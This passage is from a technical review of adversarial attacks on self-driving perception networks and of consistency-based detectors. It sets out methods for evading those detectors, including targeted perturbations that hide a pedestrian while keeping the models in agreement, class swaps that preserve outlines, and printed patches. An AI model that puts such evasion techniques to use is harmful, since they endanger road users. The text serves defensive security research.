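Whether the two models should be similar probably depends on the attacker. An attacker who targets one model and ignores the other doesn't control how the attack affects the second, and two similar models may then fail in conflicting ways. An attacker who wants both to make the same mistake should find similar models easier to fool, because a change to the input that shifts one model's output is more likely to shift the other's the same way. *Attacking all tasks at once using adversarial examples* (2025) found that sharing parameters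 between tasks makes attacks transfer more easily between them. Chen and colleagues limit their recommendation to the attacker they assume, and elsewhere in the paper they suggest that a separate backbone for each task may be more secure.

### Joint and adaptive attacks

Chen and colleagues also tried a joint attack on both models of a pair, and an adaptive attack that adds a term to reward agreement:

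L_total = β · L_con + (1 − β) · (L_det + L_seg)

L_con is the cosine similarity between the two models' object proposals, which are the candidate boxes each model produces before removing duplicates. The weight β ranges from 0 to 1, and higher values put more emphasis on agreement.

| Attack | mAP of the detector | mAP of the segmentation model | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
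| Detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation model only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The consistency score is more than three times as high under the joint attack as under attacks on one model, although the joint attack is not designed to make the models agree. Presumably, the perturbation makes both models detect some of the same false objects. The edge-consistency detector, by contrast, caught joint attacks about as often as attacks on segmentation alone. Still, Chen and colleagues found the scores under the joint attack easy to distinguish from those of clean images.

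The adaptive attack raises the average score to 0.52 and still leaves both models almost useless. As β increases, the scores move closer to those of clean images and the AUC falls, reaching about 0.95 at β = 0.995, the hardest setting the researchers show. They conclude that the defence is effective against the adaptive attack, but say the attack's loss function could be improved.

An AUC of 0.95 can still mean many missed attacks once false alarms have to be rare. If clean and attacked scores both followed normal distributions with the same spread, the detection rates would be as follows:

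| AUC | Detection rate at 5% false positives | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 22% |

At 20 images per second, a false positive rate of 0.1% means one false alarm every 50 seconds on average. The real distributions probably have other shapes, so these rates are rough. But they suggest the adaptive attack harms the detector more than the small drop in AUC implies.

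This test also didn't use one of the recommended pairs. The mAP figures of the pair it used match those of RetinaNet with a PVT backbone and Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, which differ in both design and backbone. The test therefore doesn't show how well the pairs with an AUC of 0.999 would withstand an adaptive attack, and they could do worse if similar models are easier to fool in the same way.

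### What a stronger attack would need

Surviving one adaptive attack doesn't prove that a defence is sound. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

The weakest part of the attack by Chen and colleagues is probably the agreement term. Cosine similarity compares two lists of numbers entry by entry, so it is informative only if corresponding entries describe the same part of the image. Even then, a perturbation could greatly increase the cosine similarity between proposals without creating any matches, because the detector counts only the final objects, and each match needs sufficient overlap and the same label.

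The attack also tries to make both models as wrong as possible, which leaves the content of the errors largely to chance. An attacker could instead choose one false description of the scene, y′, and push both models towards it by minimising

L_det(x′, y′) + L_seg(x′, y′)

where x′ is the attacked image. For a street with ten objects, y′ could list nine of them and leave out a pedestrian. If the attack succeeded, there would be nine boxes, nine masks and nine matches, so the score would be a perfect 1 even though neither model reported the pedestrian. This attack needs no agreement term, because two models that give the same false answer agree automatically. It may be harder to carry out than general damage, since both models have to reach one particular result. But the joint attack shows that a single perturbation within the same limit can destroy the output of both.

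A convincing test would run this attack on the recommended pairs at several strengths, keep only the perturbations that bring the score above the alarm threshold, and report how much damage they do. In the existing test, the adaptive attack reduced the detector's mAP to 1.2. An attacker might accept an mAP of 10, a third of the clean value, to avoid raising an alarm.

### The printed stop sign

Chen and colleagues also tried the consistency check in a car. They printed a stop sign with a perturbation designed to fool the object detector and drove towards it from 50 metres away. The models and the check ran on a medium-performance processor. At distances of 25 and 20 metres, the object detector missed the sign while the segmentation model still found it. The check detected the contradiction and logged an alarm, but the car did not act on the alarm.

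The test shows that the check can run on board and react to a printed attack. But it involved only one sign, and Chen and colleagues report neither a detection rate over repeated drives nor a count of false alarms on ordinary roads.

The road test was also a favourable case. They made the sign with the method that Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, had developed against one version of Faster R-CNN. In the 2018 drive-by tests, that model recognised one of the altered signs as a stop sign in only one of 405 video frames. But the signs transferred poorly to other models. When the 2018 group showed 15 photographs of a different altered sign to seven other detectors, six of them found a stop sign in all 15 and the seventh found one in 12. A second model would therefore be expected to recognise the sign. The road test supports the usual argument for adding a second model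 that the attack doesn't affect, but it doesn't test the finding that similar models fail differently.

Traffic could also hide an attack. If the sign was the only object in view and the object detector missed it, the score would fall to 0. If both models also detected ten cars, there would be 10 boxes, 11 masks and 10 matches, and the score would be 0.95. The pair in the adaptive test averaged only 0.91 on clean images, so a threshold low enough to avoid frequent false alarms would miss the attack.

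Hiding a sign for a few metres may not affect a real car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The paper found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack on such a system has to hide the sign at every moment when the car could detect it, so failing to detect the sign at 25 and 20 metres would have no effect if the car had already detected it at 40.

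### The comparison with RobustDet

Chen and colleagues compared their detector with an existing defence, RobustDet, from *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022). RobustDet is designed to detect objects correctly even in attacked images. A small additional network estimates whether the image is clean or attacked, and the object detector adjusts its convolutional layers accordingly, without raising an alarm.

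Chen and colleagues applied the method to Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and attacked both the standard and the hardened version. The attack reduced the mAP of the standard version from 30.2 to 0.18. The hardened version fell from 19.8 to 6.2, so it was more robust but had lost a third of its accuracy on clean images. The main comparison is this:

| Defence | "Detection rate" | Size | Images per second |
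|---|---|---|---|
| RobustDet | 19% | 643 MB | 11 |
| Box–mask detector | 99.9% | 350 MB | 20 |

The box–mask detector's rate is the share of attacked images that raise an alarm, while RobustDet's is the share in which the predicted objects agree well enough with the correct ones. In the 19% of cases where RobustDet succeeds, the car can carry on with a usable list of objects. An alarm from the box–mask detector signals that something is wrong but doesn't give the car a reliable list. The comparison leaves out the box–mask detector's false positive rate.

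The hardened model also performed worse than the original. On the PASCAL VOC image collection, Dong and colleagues reported that RobustDet lowered clean mAP only from 77.5 to 75.4, and that its mAP was 41.5 and 45.2 under two kinds of PGD attack. They used a different base model and a maximum change of 8 per pixel value, half of what Chen and colleagues used. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that better training settings could improve their version.

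*AdROD* (2026), a hardened detector for driving that also works with Faster R-CNN, would make a more up-to-date comparison, although its tests cover perturbations on single objects such as stop signs.

A fairer test would count how often the car receives either the right objects or a warning on attacked images, and how often it receives the right objects without a warning on clean images. This would allow hardened models and alarms to be compared on the same scale. A carmaker could also combine the two by using hardened models in the box–mask detector.

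The box–mask detector has the better figures for size and speed. Its 350 MB include both the object detection and instance segmentation models, so a car that already runs them would need hardly any extra computation.

### Separate networks

All eleven models are separate networks. Chen and colleagues chose this arrangement because they want the method to work with or without a shared encoder, but they tested it only without one. The two models in each of their best pairs share a backbone design, and Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN are nearly the same network apart from the mask output. However, the detection models were trained on up to 70,000 BDD100K images and the segmentation models on 7,000 from a different part of the collection, so their weights differ and the same perturbation produces different features in each.

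In a multi-task network, both decoders receive the same corrupted features. They could still produce contradictory lists of objects, or they could output the same false objects more often than separate networks do. The 30 pairs don't show which happens, so the AUC of 0.999 can't be assumed to hold for the shared-encoder networks that many driving systems use.

The results don't apply to depth either. The consistency score counts matches between two lists of objects, but a depth map contains no list, and semantic segmentation merges neighbouring objects of the same class. Checking one against the other would need a new definition of a match. Chen and colleagues suggest this combination for future work, along with checks on more than two tasks, though Klingner and colleagues had already compared depth with semantic segmentation through edges.

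## Attacks that corrupt one task and leave the others intact

A selective attack makes one task's output wrong and keeps the others right. An attacker often doesn't need to damage several outputs at once, as a joint attack does, because a car that fails to recognise pedestrians is dangerous even if it measures every distance correctly. Obvious errors in the other outputs also make it more likely that someone notices the attack.

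Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, applied this reasoning to the classes within one segmentation. Their attacker wants to hide pedestrians from an emergency braking system, and is least likely to be noticed if the rest of the segmentation looks as expected. They created target segmentations by giving each pedestrian pixel the class of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel, then searched for a single perturbation that pushes the network towards the target for any Cityscapes image. The perturbation changed each pixel value by at most 10. In new images, it hid 92% of pedestrian pixels and preserved the class of 86% of the other pixels.

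Attacking one task without affecting the others is harder, because a perturbation that changes the shared features can affect every decoder. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021) measured these side effects on 100 images by attacking one task at a time in a network that predicts distance, segmentation, motion and object boxes. A white-box attack on segmentation cut its mIoU by 87% and the mAP of object detection by 38%. The distance map changed by only 0.032 (root mean square), compared with 0.126 when they attacked distance and 0.026 when they blurred the clean images. An attack on segmentation can thus leave depth largely intact even if the attacker doesn't try to preserve it. But when they attacked distance to make near objects look far away, the segmentation mIoU fell by 40%.

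### Raising one loss without raising the others

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks*, which they revised in 2026, make the protection of the other tasks part of the attack. They look for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise L_target(x + δ, y_target)

subject to L_i(x + δ, y_i) ≤ L_i(x, y_i) for every other task i, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The first condition is that no other task's loss may be higher than on the clean image. The second limits the size of the perturbation. In practice, the attack maximises a weighted sum of the losses, with a positive weight for the target task and negative weights for the others. Setting the weights by hand or automatically gives similar results.

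The next table shows Guo and colleagues' results on NYUv2's indoor images for PGD, with weights set by hand and each pixel value changed by at most 8. The ordinary attack places no constraint on the other tasks. They give no units for depth errors, so only the ratios are informative.

| Target | Attack | Segmentation mIoU (%) | Depth error | Error of the normals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46.6 | 40.6 | 23.4° |
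| Segmentation | Ordinary | 10.1 | 78.4 | 36.2° |
| Segmentation | Selective | 13.0 | 37.9 | 22.6° |
| Depth | Ordinary | 14.6 | 240.5 | 41.2° |
| Depth | Selective | 47.1 | 229.6 | 22.0° |
| Normals | Ordinary | 18.9 | 93.4 | 68.1° |
| Normals | Selective | 47.7 | 39.9 | 66.6° |

The selective attack damages its target nearly as much as the ordinary attack does. The other two outputs become slightly more accurate than on clean images because the negative weights push them towards the correct answers.

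On Cityscapes, the network predicts segmentation, part segmentation (which labels the parts of objects) and disparity, a stand-in for depth that is larger for nearer objects. The settings are the same.

| Target | Attack | Segmentation mIoU (%) | Part segmentation mIoU (%) | Disparity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 54.2 | 51.8 | 81.5 |
| Segmentation | Ordinary | 11.3 | 19.2 | 164.2 |
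| Segmentation | Selective | 10.6 | 51.8 | 78.7 |
| Part segmentation | Ordinary | 25.8 | 14.7 | 153.1 |
| Part segmentation | Selective | 55.1 | 12.6 | 79.1 |
| Disparity | Ordinary | 16.1 | 14.2 | 824.8 |
| Disparity | Selective | 55.1 | 52.5 | 1,014.7 |

Here the selective attack damages its target even more than the ordinary attack does. This is odd, because the added condition of leaving other tasks intact can't increase the maximum damage an attacker could do to the target. The ordinary attack on disparity also damages part segmentation more than the attack aimed at part segmentation does. One explanation is that the ordinary attack was also designed to raise the other tasks' losses, so less of the perturbation went toward damaging its target. If so, the table shows more damage to the other outputs than a plain single-task attack would cause.

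Even when the perturbation is weak, with a maximum change of 2, the selective attack on segmentation cuts the Cityscapes mIoU from 54.2 to 25.3 and leaves the other two outputs at least as accurate as before.

### Adversarially trained networks

Guo and colleagues repeated the attacks on networks they had trained on PGD-attacked images. The table gives the result for the attacked task only, again with a maximum change of 8 and weights set by hand.

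| Attacked task | Clean | Undefended, ordinary | Undefended, selective | Trained, ordinary | Trained, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 segmentation (mIoU, %) | 46.6 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 23.3 | 27.5 |
| NYUv2 depth (error) | 40.6 | 240.5 | 229.6 | 76.3 | 69.6 |
| NYUv2 normals (error) | 23.4° | 68.1° | 66.6° | 35.9° | 35.3° |
| Cityscapes segmentation (mIoU, %) | 54.2 | 11.3 | 10.6 | 27.1 | 32.6 |
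| Cityscapes part segmentation (mIoU, %) | 51.8 | 14.7 | 12.6 | 30.4 | 34.0 |
| Cityscapes disparity (error) | 81.5 | 824.8 | 1,014.7 | 128.0 | 112.9 |

Adversarial training greatly reduces the damage. The selective attack multiplies the disparity error by 12 on the undefended network but by only 1.4 on the adversarially trained one. On the adversarially trained networks, the selective attack is weaker than the ordinary attack for all six tasks. It still cuts the mIoU for Cityscapes segmentation by about two-fifths, while the other outputs stay close to their clean figures or improve on them.

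However, Guo and colleagues list identical clean figures for the undefended and adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training usually changes clean accuracy, so the trained networks' own clean figures are probably missing. Without them, we can't tell exactly how much of the remaining loss the attack caused.

### Damaging a task the attacker can't see

An attacker normally needs access to a task's decoder to raise that task's loss. In *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues (2024) found a way to attack a hidden task without its decoder or any labels for it. Their attacker knows the shared encoder, which is realistic when a developer builds on a publicly available one, and has labelled data for the visible tasks.

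The method relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an ability when further training leaves it out. The attacker copies the network and trains the copy on the visible tasks only. The copy's encoder, F′, gradually stops extracting what the hidden task needs. The attacker then looks for a perturbation that makes the original encoder, F, produce the copy's features, by minimising

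‖F(x + δ) − F′(x)‖

Some tasks are hard to forget, so a stronger version exaggerates the change in the features by a factor β and adds the visible tasks' loss, with a weight γ, to protect them:

‖F(x + δ) − [F(x) + β · (F′(x) − F(x))]‖ + γ · L_visible

Zhe and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces and clothes, with a perturbation strength of 8. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The stronger version uses β = 20 and γ = 1. The clean figures for the visible tasks are averages of those tasks' accuracies.

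| Hidden task | Hidden: clean | Hidden: basic attack | Hidden: stronger attack | Visible: clean | Visible: basic attack | Visible: stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 92.1 | 49.2 | 30.6 | 90.0 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Wearing lipstick or not | 93.0 | 88.3 | 38.6 | 89.8 | 93.7 | 99.8 |
| Sleeve length | 85.7 | 62.9 | 17.7 | 76.4 | 99.6 | 96.0 |

The basic attack reduces smile recognition to the level of random guessing, which would get about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right. The stronger attack makes most of the answers wrong. The attack also worked when the attacker could observe only the outputs of the visible decoders.

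These tasks produce one label per image, so the results may not carry over to a driving network. Klingner and colleagues' segmentation decoder also receives detailed features through skip connections, which the attacker would have to imitate too. Still, a carmaker that uses a public encoder can't assume that keeping a decoder secret protects that decoder's task.

### Would a correct depth map reveal the attack?

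Neither Guo and colleagues nor Zhe and colleagues tested a consistency detector, so whether one would catch their attacks can only be inferred from how the checks work.

A monitor that measures the accuracy of each task separately would detect no problem in the tasks the attacker protects. It could detect the damage to the attacked task only by comparing the output with correct answers, and a moving car has no correct segmentation to use. Leaving the other tasks intact helps a consistency check, however, because an accurate depth map can conflict with a false segmentation. This fits the results for single-task attacks. Klingner and colleagues caught most strong attacks on segmentation or depth alone, and Chen and colleagues measured low agreement after attacks on one model.

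The NYUv2 figures give a rough estimate of when an attack on surface normals must increase their disagreement with the depth map. The angle between two estimates of a normal is at most the sum of their errors and at least the difference. Suppose normals derived from the depth map are off by e on average. They then differ from the predicted normals by an average of at most 23.4° + e on clean images and at least 66.6° − e under the selective attack on normals, so the disagreement must rise if e is below 21.6°. With a maximum change of 2, the predicted normals are off by 41.1°, and e has to be below 8.8° to guarantee a rise. The calculation assumes that the attack doesn't change the slopes in the depth map, but Guo and colleagues measured only distances.

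An attack on depth can also make the depth map contradict a correct segmentation. The perturbations in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (2020) remove chosen pedestrians or vehicles from a depth map, or move them sideways, with little change to the rest of the scene. If the segmentation still showed a removed pedestrian, the pedestrian's outline would not match any sharp change in depth.

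### Which false labels leave a contradiction

When the attacker targets segmentation, the result depends on which false labels the pixels receive. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks that relabel one object as another, objects as background, background as objects, or one kind of background as another. They study backdoors, which an attacker plants in the training data, but an attacker using a perturbation could aim for the same false labels.

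The six-pixel row from the edge-consistency detector shows how much the choice matters. The scores compare segmentation edges with depth edges, and depth is correct throughout. The boundary lies after pixel 3, where depth jumps in every row except the one with the kerb.

| True classes | False classes | SSIM before | SSIM after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, distant road | Road, road | 1 | 0 |
| Car, building | Road, building | 1 | 1 |
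| Road, pavement | Pavement, pavement | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian, building | Car, building | 1 | 1 |

Relabelling a car as road removes the car's outline from the segmentation map only where the background is also road. Where the background is a building, the class still changes at the car's edge, so the segmentation and depth edges still agree. A check that used the meaning of the classes could find a different contradiction, because the back of the car is upright and at nearly the same distance from top to bottom, while a road recedes.

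Relabelling the whole road as pavement improves the segmentation's agreement with the depth map, because it removes the segmentation edge at the kerb, where the depth map has no edge. The segmentation–image score may fall, but one low score doesn't raise an alarm. Relabelling only a patch of road is easier to detect, because the patch's outline appears in neither the image nor the depth map.

### Swapping classes without moving an outline

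The segmentation edge map records only where the class changes, so an attacker can change the labels without altering the map. If every road pixel becomes pavement and every pavement pixel becomes road, every outline stays where it was, as it does under any relabelling that gives each class its own new label. The edge comparison between segmentation and depth can't detect the swap, however accurate the depth map is and wherever the threshold lies, but the car would treat the pavement as road. Surface normals wouldn't help either, since both surfaces are flat and face upwards.

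The attack by Guo and colleagues doesn't aim for this. It makes the segmentation as wrong as possible without choosing the false labels, which probably destroys many outlines. To swap classes, the attacker would instead minimise

L_seg(x + δ, y_swapped)

under the same condition on the depth loss. Nobody appears to have tried this on a driving network, but Metzen and colleagues provide some evidence that it is feasible. In another experiment, a single perturbation with a maximum change of 10 made their network output the segmentation of one fixed, unrelated street, with 91% of pixels matching on new images. A swap may be easier, because the desired outlines already exist in the image. Their network predicted only segmentation, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether depth would stay correct.

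Noise in the image might still trigger the 2022 detector, but detecting the swap itself requires information about what the classes mean, which depth can sometimes supply. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 60 pixels wide at a distance of 10 metres is 0.6 metres wide, which is too narrow for a car but plausible for a pedestrian. The box–mask detector compares labels directly, so a pedestrian mask relabelled as a car would no longer match a correct pedestrian box. But it covers only objects, so it can't check road or pavement, which have no boxes.

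The segmentation's own uncertainty is another possible signal. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) tested a detector based on this uncertainty in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*. Some of the attacks they tested relabel all cars or all pedestrians as street. The detector uses measures such as entropy, which is high when a pixel's probability is spread over several classes. With 19 classes and entropy scaled from 0 to 1, a pixel split evenly between road and pavement has an entropy of 0.24, while one that is 98% road and 2% pavement has 0.03. Averaged over the attacks and networks, the detector correctly classified 89% of images as clean or attacked at the best threshold. It needs no second task, but Maag and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to it. An attacker who knew about the detector could keep optimising until the network was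 confident in the swapped classes.

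## Attacks confined to one part of the image

FGSM and PGD can change every value in the image, which requires access to the camera signal. An attacker without that access can still print a pattern and put it where the car will pass. For this reason, *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats printed patches as more practical than noise spread over the whole image, though people can easily see them. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that their detector might perform worse against local perturbations because it judges the image as a whole, but their experiments include no patches.

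### What an average hides

The edge-consistency detector averages SSIM over the whole image, and SSIM at any position lies between −1 and 1. If an attack affects 1% of the positions, the average can drop by at most 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, and only if all of them fall from 1 to −1. More realistically, agreement in the affected area might fall from 0.44, the average clean score for segmentation and depth, to 0, which would lower the image average by 0.0044.

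SSIM is computed over windows, so it changes over a slightly larger area than the one with wrong predictions. The network processes KITTI images at 640 by 192 pixels, so a square covering 1% of the image is about 35 pixels wide. An 11 by 11 pixel window can be centred five pixels outside that square and still include part of it, so SSIM changes over a square about 45 pixels wide, or 1.6% of the image. The largest possible drop is 0.033.

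Whether such a drop raises an alarm depends on how much the scores of clean images vary. If they followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, a threshold that flags 5% of clean images would be 0.049 below the average. A single check would then raise alarms at these rates:

| SSIM in the affected 1% of positions | Drop in the average | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 5% |
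| Falls from 0.44 to 0 | 0.0044 | 6.7% |
| Falls from 1 to −1 | 0.02 | 16% |

A local attack on depth can also slightly affect the rest of the image, because the detector divides inverse depth by its average. If that average is 0.05 and the attack makes a typical 1% of the image appear 3 metres away, the average rises to 0.053. Depth edges everywhere else then shrink by about 5%.

### Patches that change distant predictions

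The calculation depends on how much of the output changes, which can be far more than the patch covers. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) computed one patch per network, placed it in the centre of Cityscapes images and measured how many pixels changed class.

| Network | Patch covers 1% of the image | 2.3% | 4% | 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
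| FCN | 2% | 4% | 9% | 18% |
| DANet | 4% | 10% | 15% | 42% |
| PSPNet | 3% | 11% | 27% | 83% |
| PSANet | 37% | 60% | 70% | 90% |

FCN, the oldest of the four, classifies each pixel mainly from the pixels around it. The others also gather information from across the image, which makes them more accurate on clean images but lets a patch influence distant pixels. Klingner and colleagues' network has only convolutional layers and no special mechanism for gathering distant information, so it probably behaves more like FCN.

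An attacker can hide an object without changing its pixels. In another experiment, Nakka and Salzmann changed only background pixels at least 100 pixels away from any vehicle or person. PSANet then gave 65% of the targeted pixels the class of the nearest background, while FCN was unaffected. Because the image around the hidden object has no added noise, only the false prediction can lower the agreement between depth and segmentation there.

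### Comparing overlapping crops

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) had already tested a consistency check that needs only one task. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, they compared segmentations of overlapping crops of an image. The class a network gives a pixel depends on its surroundings, and an attacker usually computes the perturbation for the whole image, so removing some of those surroundings by cropping weakens the attack. The network may then give the same pixels different classes in two overlapping crops, whereas on a clean image the classes mostly agree.

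The check picks a random 512-by-512-pixel square and a second one shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction. The network segments the two crops separately, and the check computes the mIoU between the two segmentations in the overlap, which covers 77% to 88% of each crop. It repeats this for up to 50 pairs and raises an alarm if the average mIoU is low.

Xiao and colleagues tested two attacks on two networks. The attacks replaced the whole segmentation with a chosen picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or a street without cars. With 50 pairs, the AUC was 1.00 on Cityscapes and at least 0.99 on BDD100K.

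They also tested an attacker who knows about the check. This attacker computes the perturbation at every step for both the whole image and a set of random crops, so that each crop should produce its part of the false output. The AUC remained close to 1 on Cityscapes and ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 on BDD100K with 50 pairs. A simpler check that compared segmentations before and after blurring the image failed badly against an informed attacker. In some tests its AUC fell to 0, so every attacked image looked more consistent than every clean one.

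Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness, since the attacker can't know which crops the check will choose. But they stopped the attack after about 300 steps and limited the root mean square change to about 15 on the 0–255 scale. More steps might have produced a perturbation that worked on most crops.

One of the false segmentations added a constant to every class number. Comparing segmentation edges with depth edges can't reveal this kind of class swap, but the crop check detected it with an AUC of at least 0.99 when it used five or more pairs of crops. The attack also shows that an attacker can swap the classes in a driving scene, at least on a network that predicts only segmentation.

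Fifty pairs require segmenting 100 crops, each one-eighth the size of a full Cityscapes image, which takes 12.5 times as much computation as segmenting the image once. Five pairs detected the attacks almost as well with only 1.25 times the computation.

### The crop check under local attacks

A year later, Nakka and Salzmann tested the crop check on both local and global attacks. They compared it with their own detector and with one that redraws the image from the predicted classes and looks for differences from the original. The table gives the range of AUCs over the four networks.

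| Attack | Pixels given a wrong class | Crop check | Redrawing | Nakka and Salzmann's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image changed to corrupt every prediction | 82–92% | 0.89–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Central patch used to corrupt every prediction | 4–60% | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 |
| Whole static background changed to hide moving objects | 12–14% | 0.57–0.61 | 0.69–0.76 | 0.90–1.00 |
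| Selected background patches used to hide moving objects | 1.7–43% | 0.50–0.59 | 0.65–0.82 | 0.87–1.00 |

The crop check performed well against global attacks but was close to random guessing when the attacker hid objects using selected background patches. Nakka and Salzmann attribute this to the agreement between crops, which stays much closer to that of clean images under a local attack. This fits the dilution calculation for cases where few predictions change. The check did nearly as badly when the attacker changed the whole static background, so the size of the perturbed area alone doesn't determine whether the check works.

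Dilution can't be the only cause. The central patch changed 60% of PSANet's predictions, yet the crop check's AUC was only 0.65. The check compares crops only with each other, not with the segmentation of the full image, which the car would use. Nakka and Salzmann took crops of 256 by 256 pixels from images of 1,024 by 512. With the shifts that Xiao and colleagues used, roughly a third of the pairs would miss the central patch. Those pairs would agree as they do on a clean image, however badly the patch had corrupted the full segmentation.

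Nakka and Salzmann's own detector measures how far the features at each position inside the network are from those typical of the nearest class, taking their normal spread into account. It adds up these distances over the image, and a small classifier uses the totals from all layers to detect attacks. This detector also combines all positions into one score, but a distance has no upper limit, whereas SSIM can't fall below −1. If 1% of positions have distances 50 times the usual size, the total rises by 49%, a larger change than such a small area could cause in a bounded score.

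The detector can also mark which predictions are false, with a per-pixel AUC of 0.82 to 0.98 under the local attacks. But it needs attacked images for training, and none of the attacks in the comparison was designed to evade it.

### Later detectors still average

Later work on segmentation still combines all pixels into one score. *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) averages the network's uncertainty over the image. When a patch attack was tested on two networks, the share of misclassified pixels was 36 percentage points higher on one than on the other, and the detector also worked better on the network with more misclassified pixels.

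Their detector correctly classified up to 97% of images as clean or attacked when tested on the pedestrian-hiding attack of Metzen and colleagues, which changes few predictions. In the later tests by Maag and colleagues, the AUC for attacks that delete a class was between 0.80 and 1.00 on one network. An attack can therefore be easy to detect even if it changes few predictions. But these attacks add noise to the whole image, which may change the uncertainty far from the pedestrians. The later tests did not include patches.

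*Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with the same structural weakness. It represents each class by a string of ones and zeros, and the network is trained to predict each digit separately. An attack can make the predicted digits contradict each other, and the detector measures this inconsistency at every pixel. One of its scores for the whole image is the average of this measure. Another is the share of pixels above a threshold that 85% of clean pixels stay below, so a typical clean image scores about 15%. An attack that pushed every pixel in 1% of the image above the threshold would raise that score to at most about 16%.

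### What printed patches do to depth

Printed patches can also mislead networks that estimate depth from one camera. Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, designed patterns that make the area they cover appear either 3 or 150 metres away. The patterns worked well on one depth network, both digitally and in print, but had a limited effect on a more complex one. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *SAAM*, made a patch that looks like an ordinary picture. The patch covered 0.7% of an indoor image, caused a depth error of 60% and affected nearly the whole target region.

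In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues made parts of an object disappear from the depth map by projecting light onto it. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) studies damage to the camera lens and cites an earlier attack in which printed patches on a vehicle caused average depth errors of more than 6 metres in real driving video.

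Patches that attack depth and segmentation together are the most relevant to a consistency check. In *Adversarial Manhole*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) designed one that looks like a manhole cover and makes a car's software report a nearby obstacle on an empty road. They tested it in simulated scenes on two separate networks.

| Patch aimed at | Depth error on the patch | Patch pixels no longer classed as road | Road area with a large depth error, relative to the patch |
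|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 43% | 0% | 239% |
| Segmentation | 5% | 96% | 5% |
| Both | 43% | 96% | 234% |

The depth-only patch creates a contradiction, because the segmentation still shows flat road where the depth map shows something close. The combined patch mostly avoids this by also changing the segmentation there to something other than road, so even a check that used the meaning of the classes might accept the result.

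The manhole cover also has a visible outline. If the false depth and the false class both change at that outline, the image, depth map and segmentation all have an edge in the same place. The match would be imperfect because the depth error spreads beyond the patch towards the bottom of the image, while the segmentation error is roughly confined to the patch. Nobody appears to have tested the edge-consistency detector on such a patch.

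### Running the check tile by tile

Klingner and colleagues suggest applying their detector separately to parts of the image. This would require little extra computation, because the network would still process the image only once and the detector would just average SSIM over smaller areas. It would also make a small affected area count for more in the average. If an image is divided into 50 equal tiles, an affected area that covers 1% of the image can fill half a tile. If agreement in that area falls from 0.44 to 0, the tile's average falls by 0.22, compared with 0.0044 for the whole image.

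However, every tile is another opportunity for a false alarm. If n tiles each raise one with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 50 independent tiles and a false positive rate of 5% per tile, 92% of clean images would raise an alarm. At 20 images per second, that is about 18 false alarms every second. Keeping the rate for the whole image at 5% would require a rate of about 0.1% per tile. Real tiles are not independent, since a hard shadow or a row of trees can affect several at once. This dependence would reduce the 92%, but the rate for the image can't be lower than the rate for any one tile.

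A stricter threshold misses more attacks. How many depends on how much the scores of clean tiles vary, which Klingner and colleagues do not report. Small areas usually vary more than whole images because they average over fewer windows. If tile scores followed a normal distribution and the threshold allowed 0.1% false positives, a drop of 0.22 would have these results for a single check:

| Standard deviation of clean tile scores | Distance of the threshold below the average | Chance that the attacked tile raises an alarm |
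|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 91% |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 19% |
| 0.20 | 0.62 | 2% |

Tiling could thus help a great deal or hardly at all. The position of the patch matters too. If it is centered where four tiles meet, each tile contains only a quarter of it. Overlapping tiles would solve this but create more chances for a false alarm.

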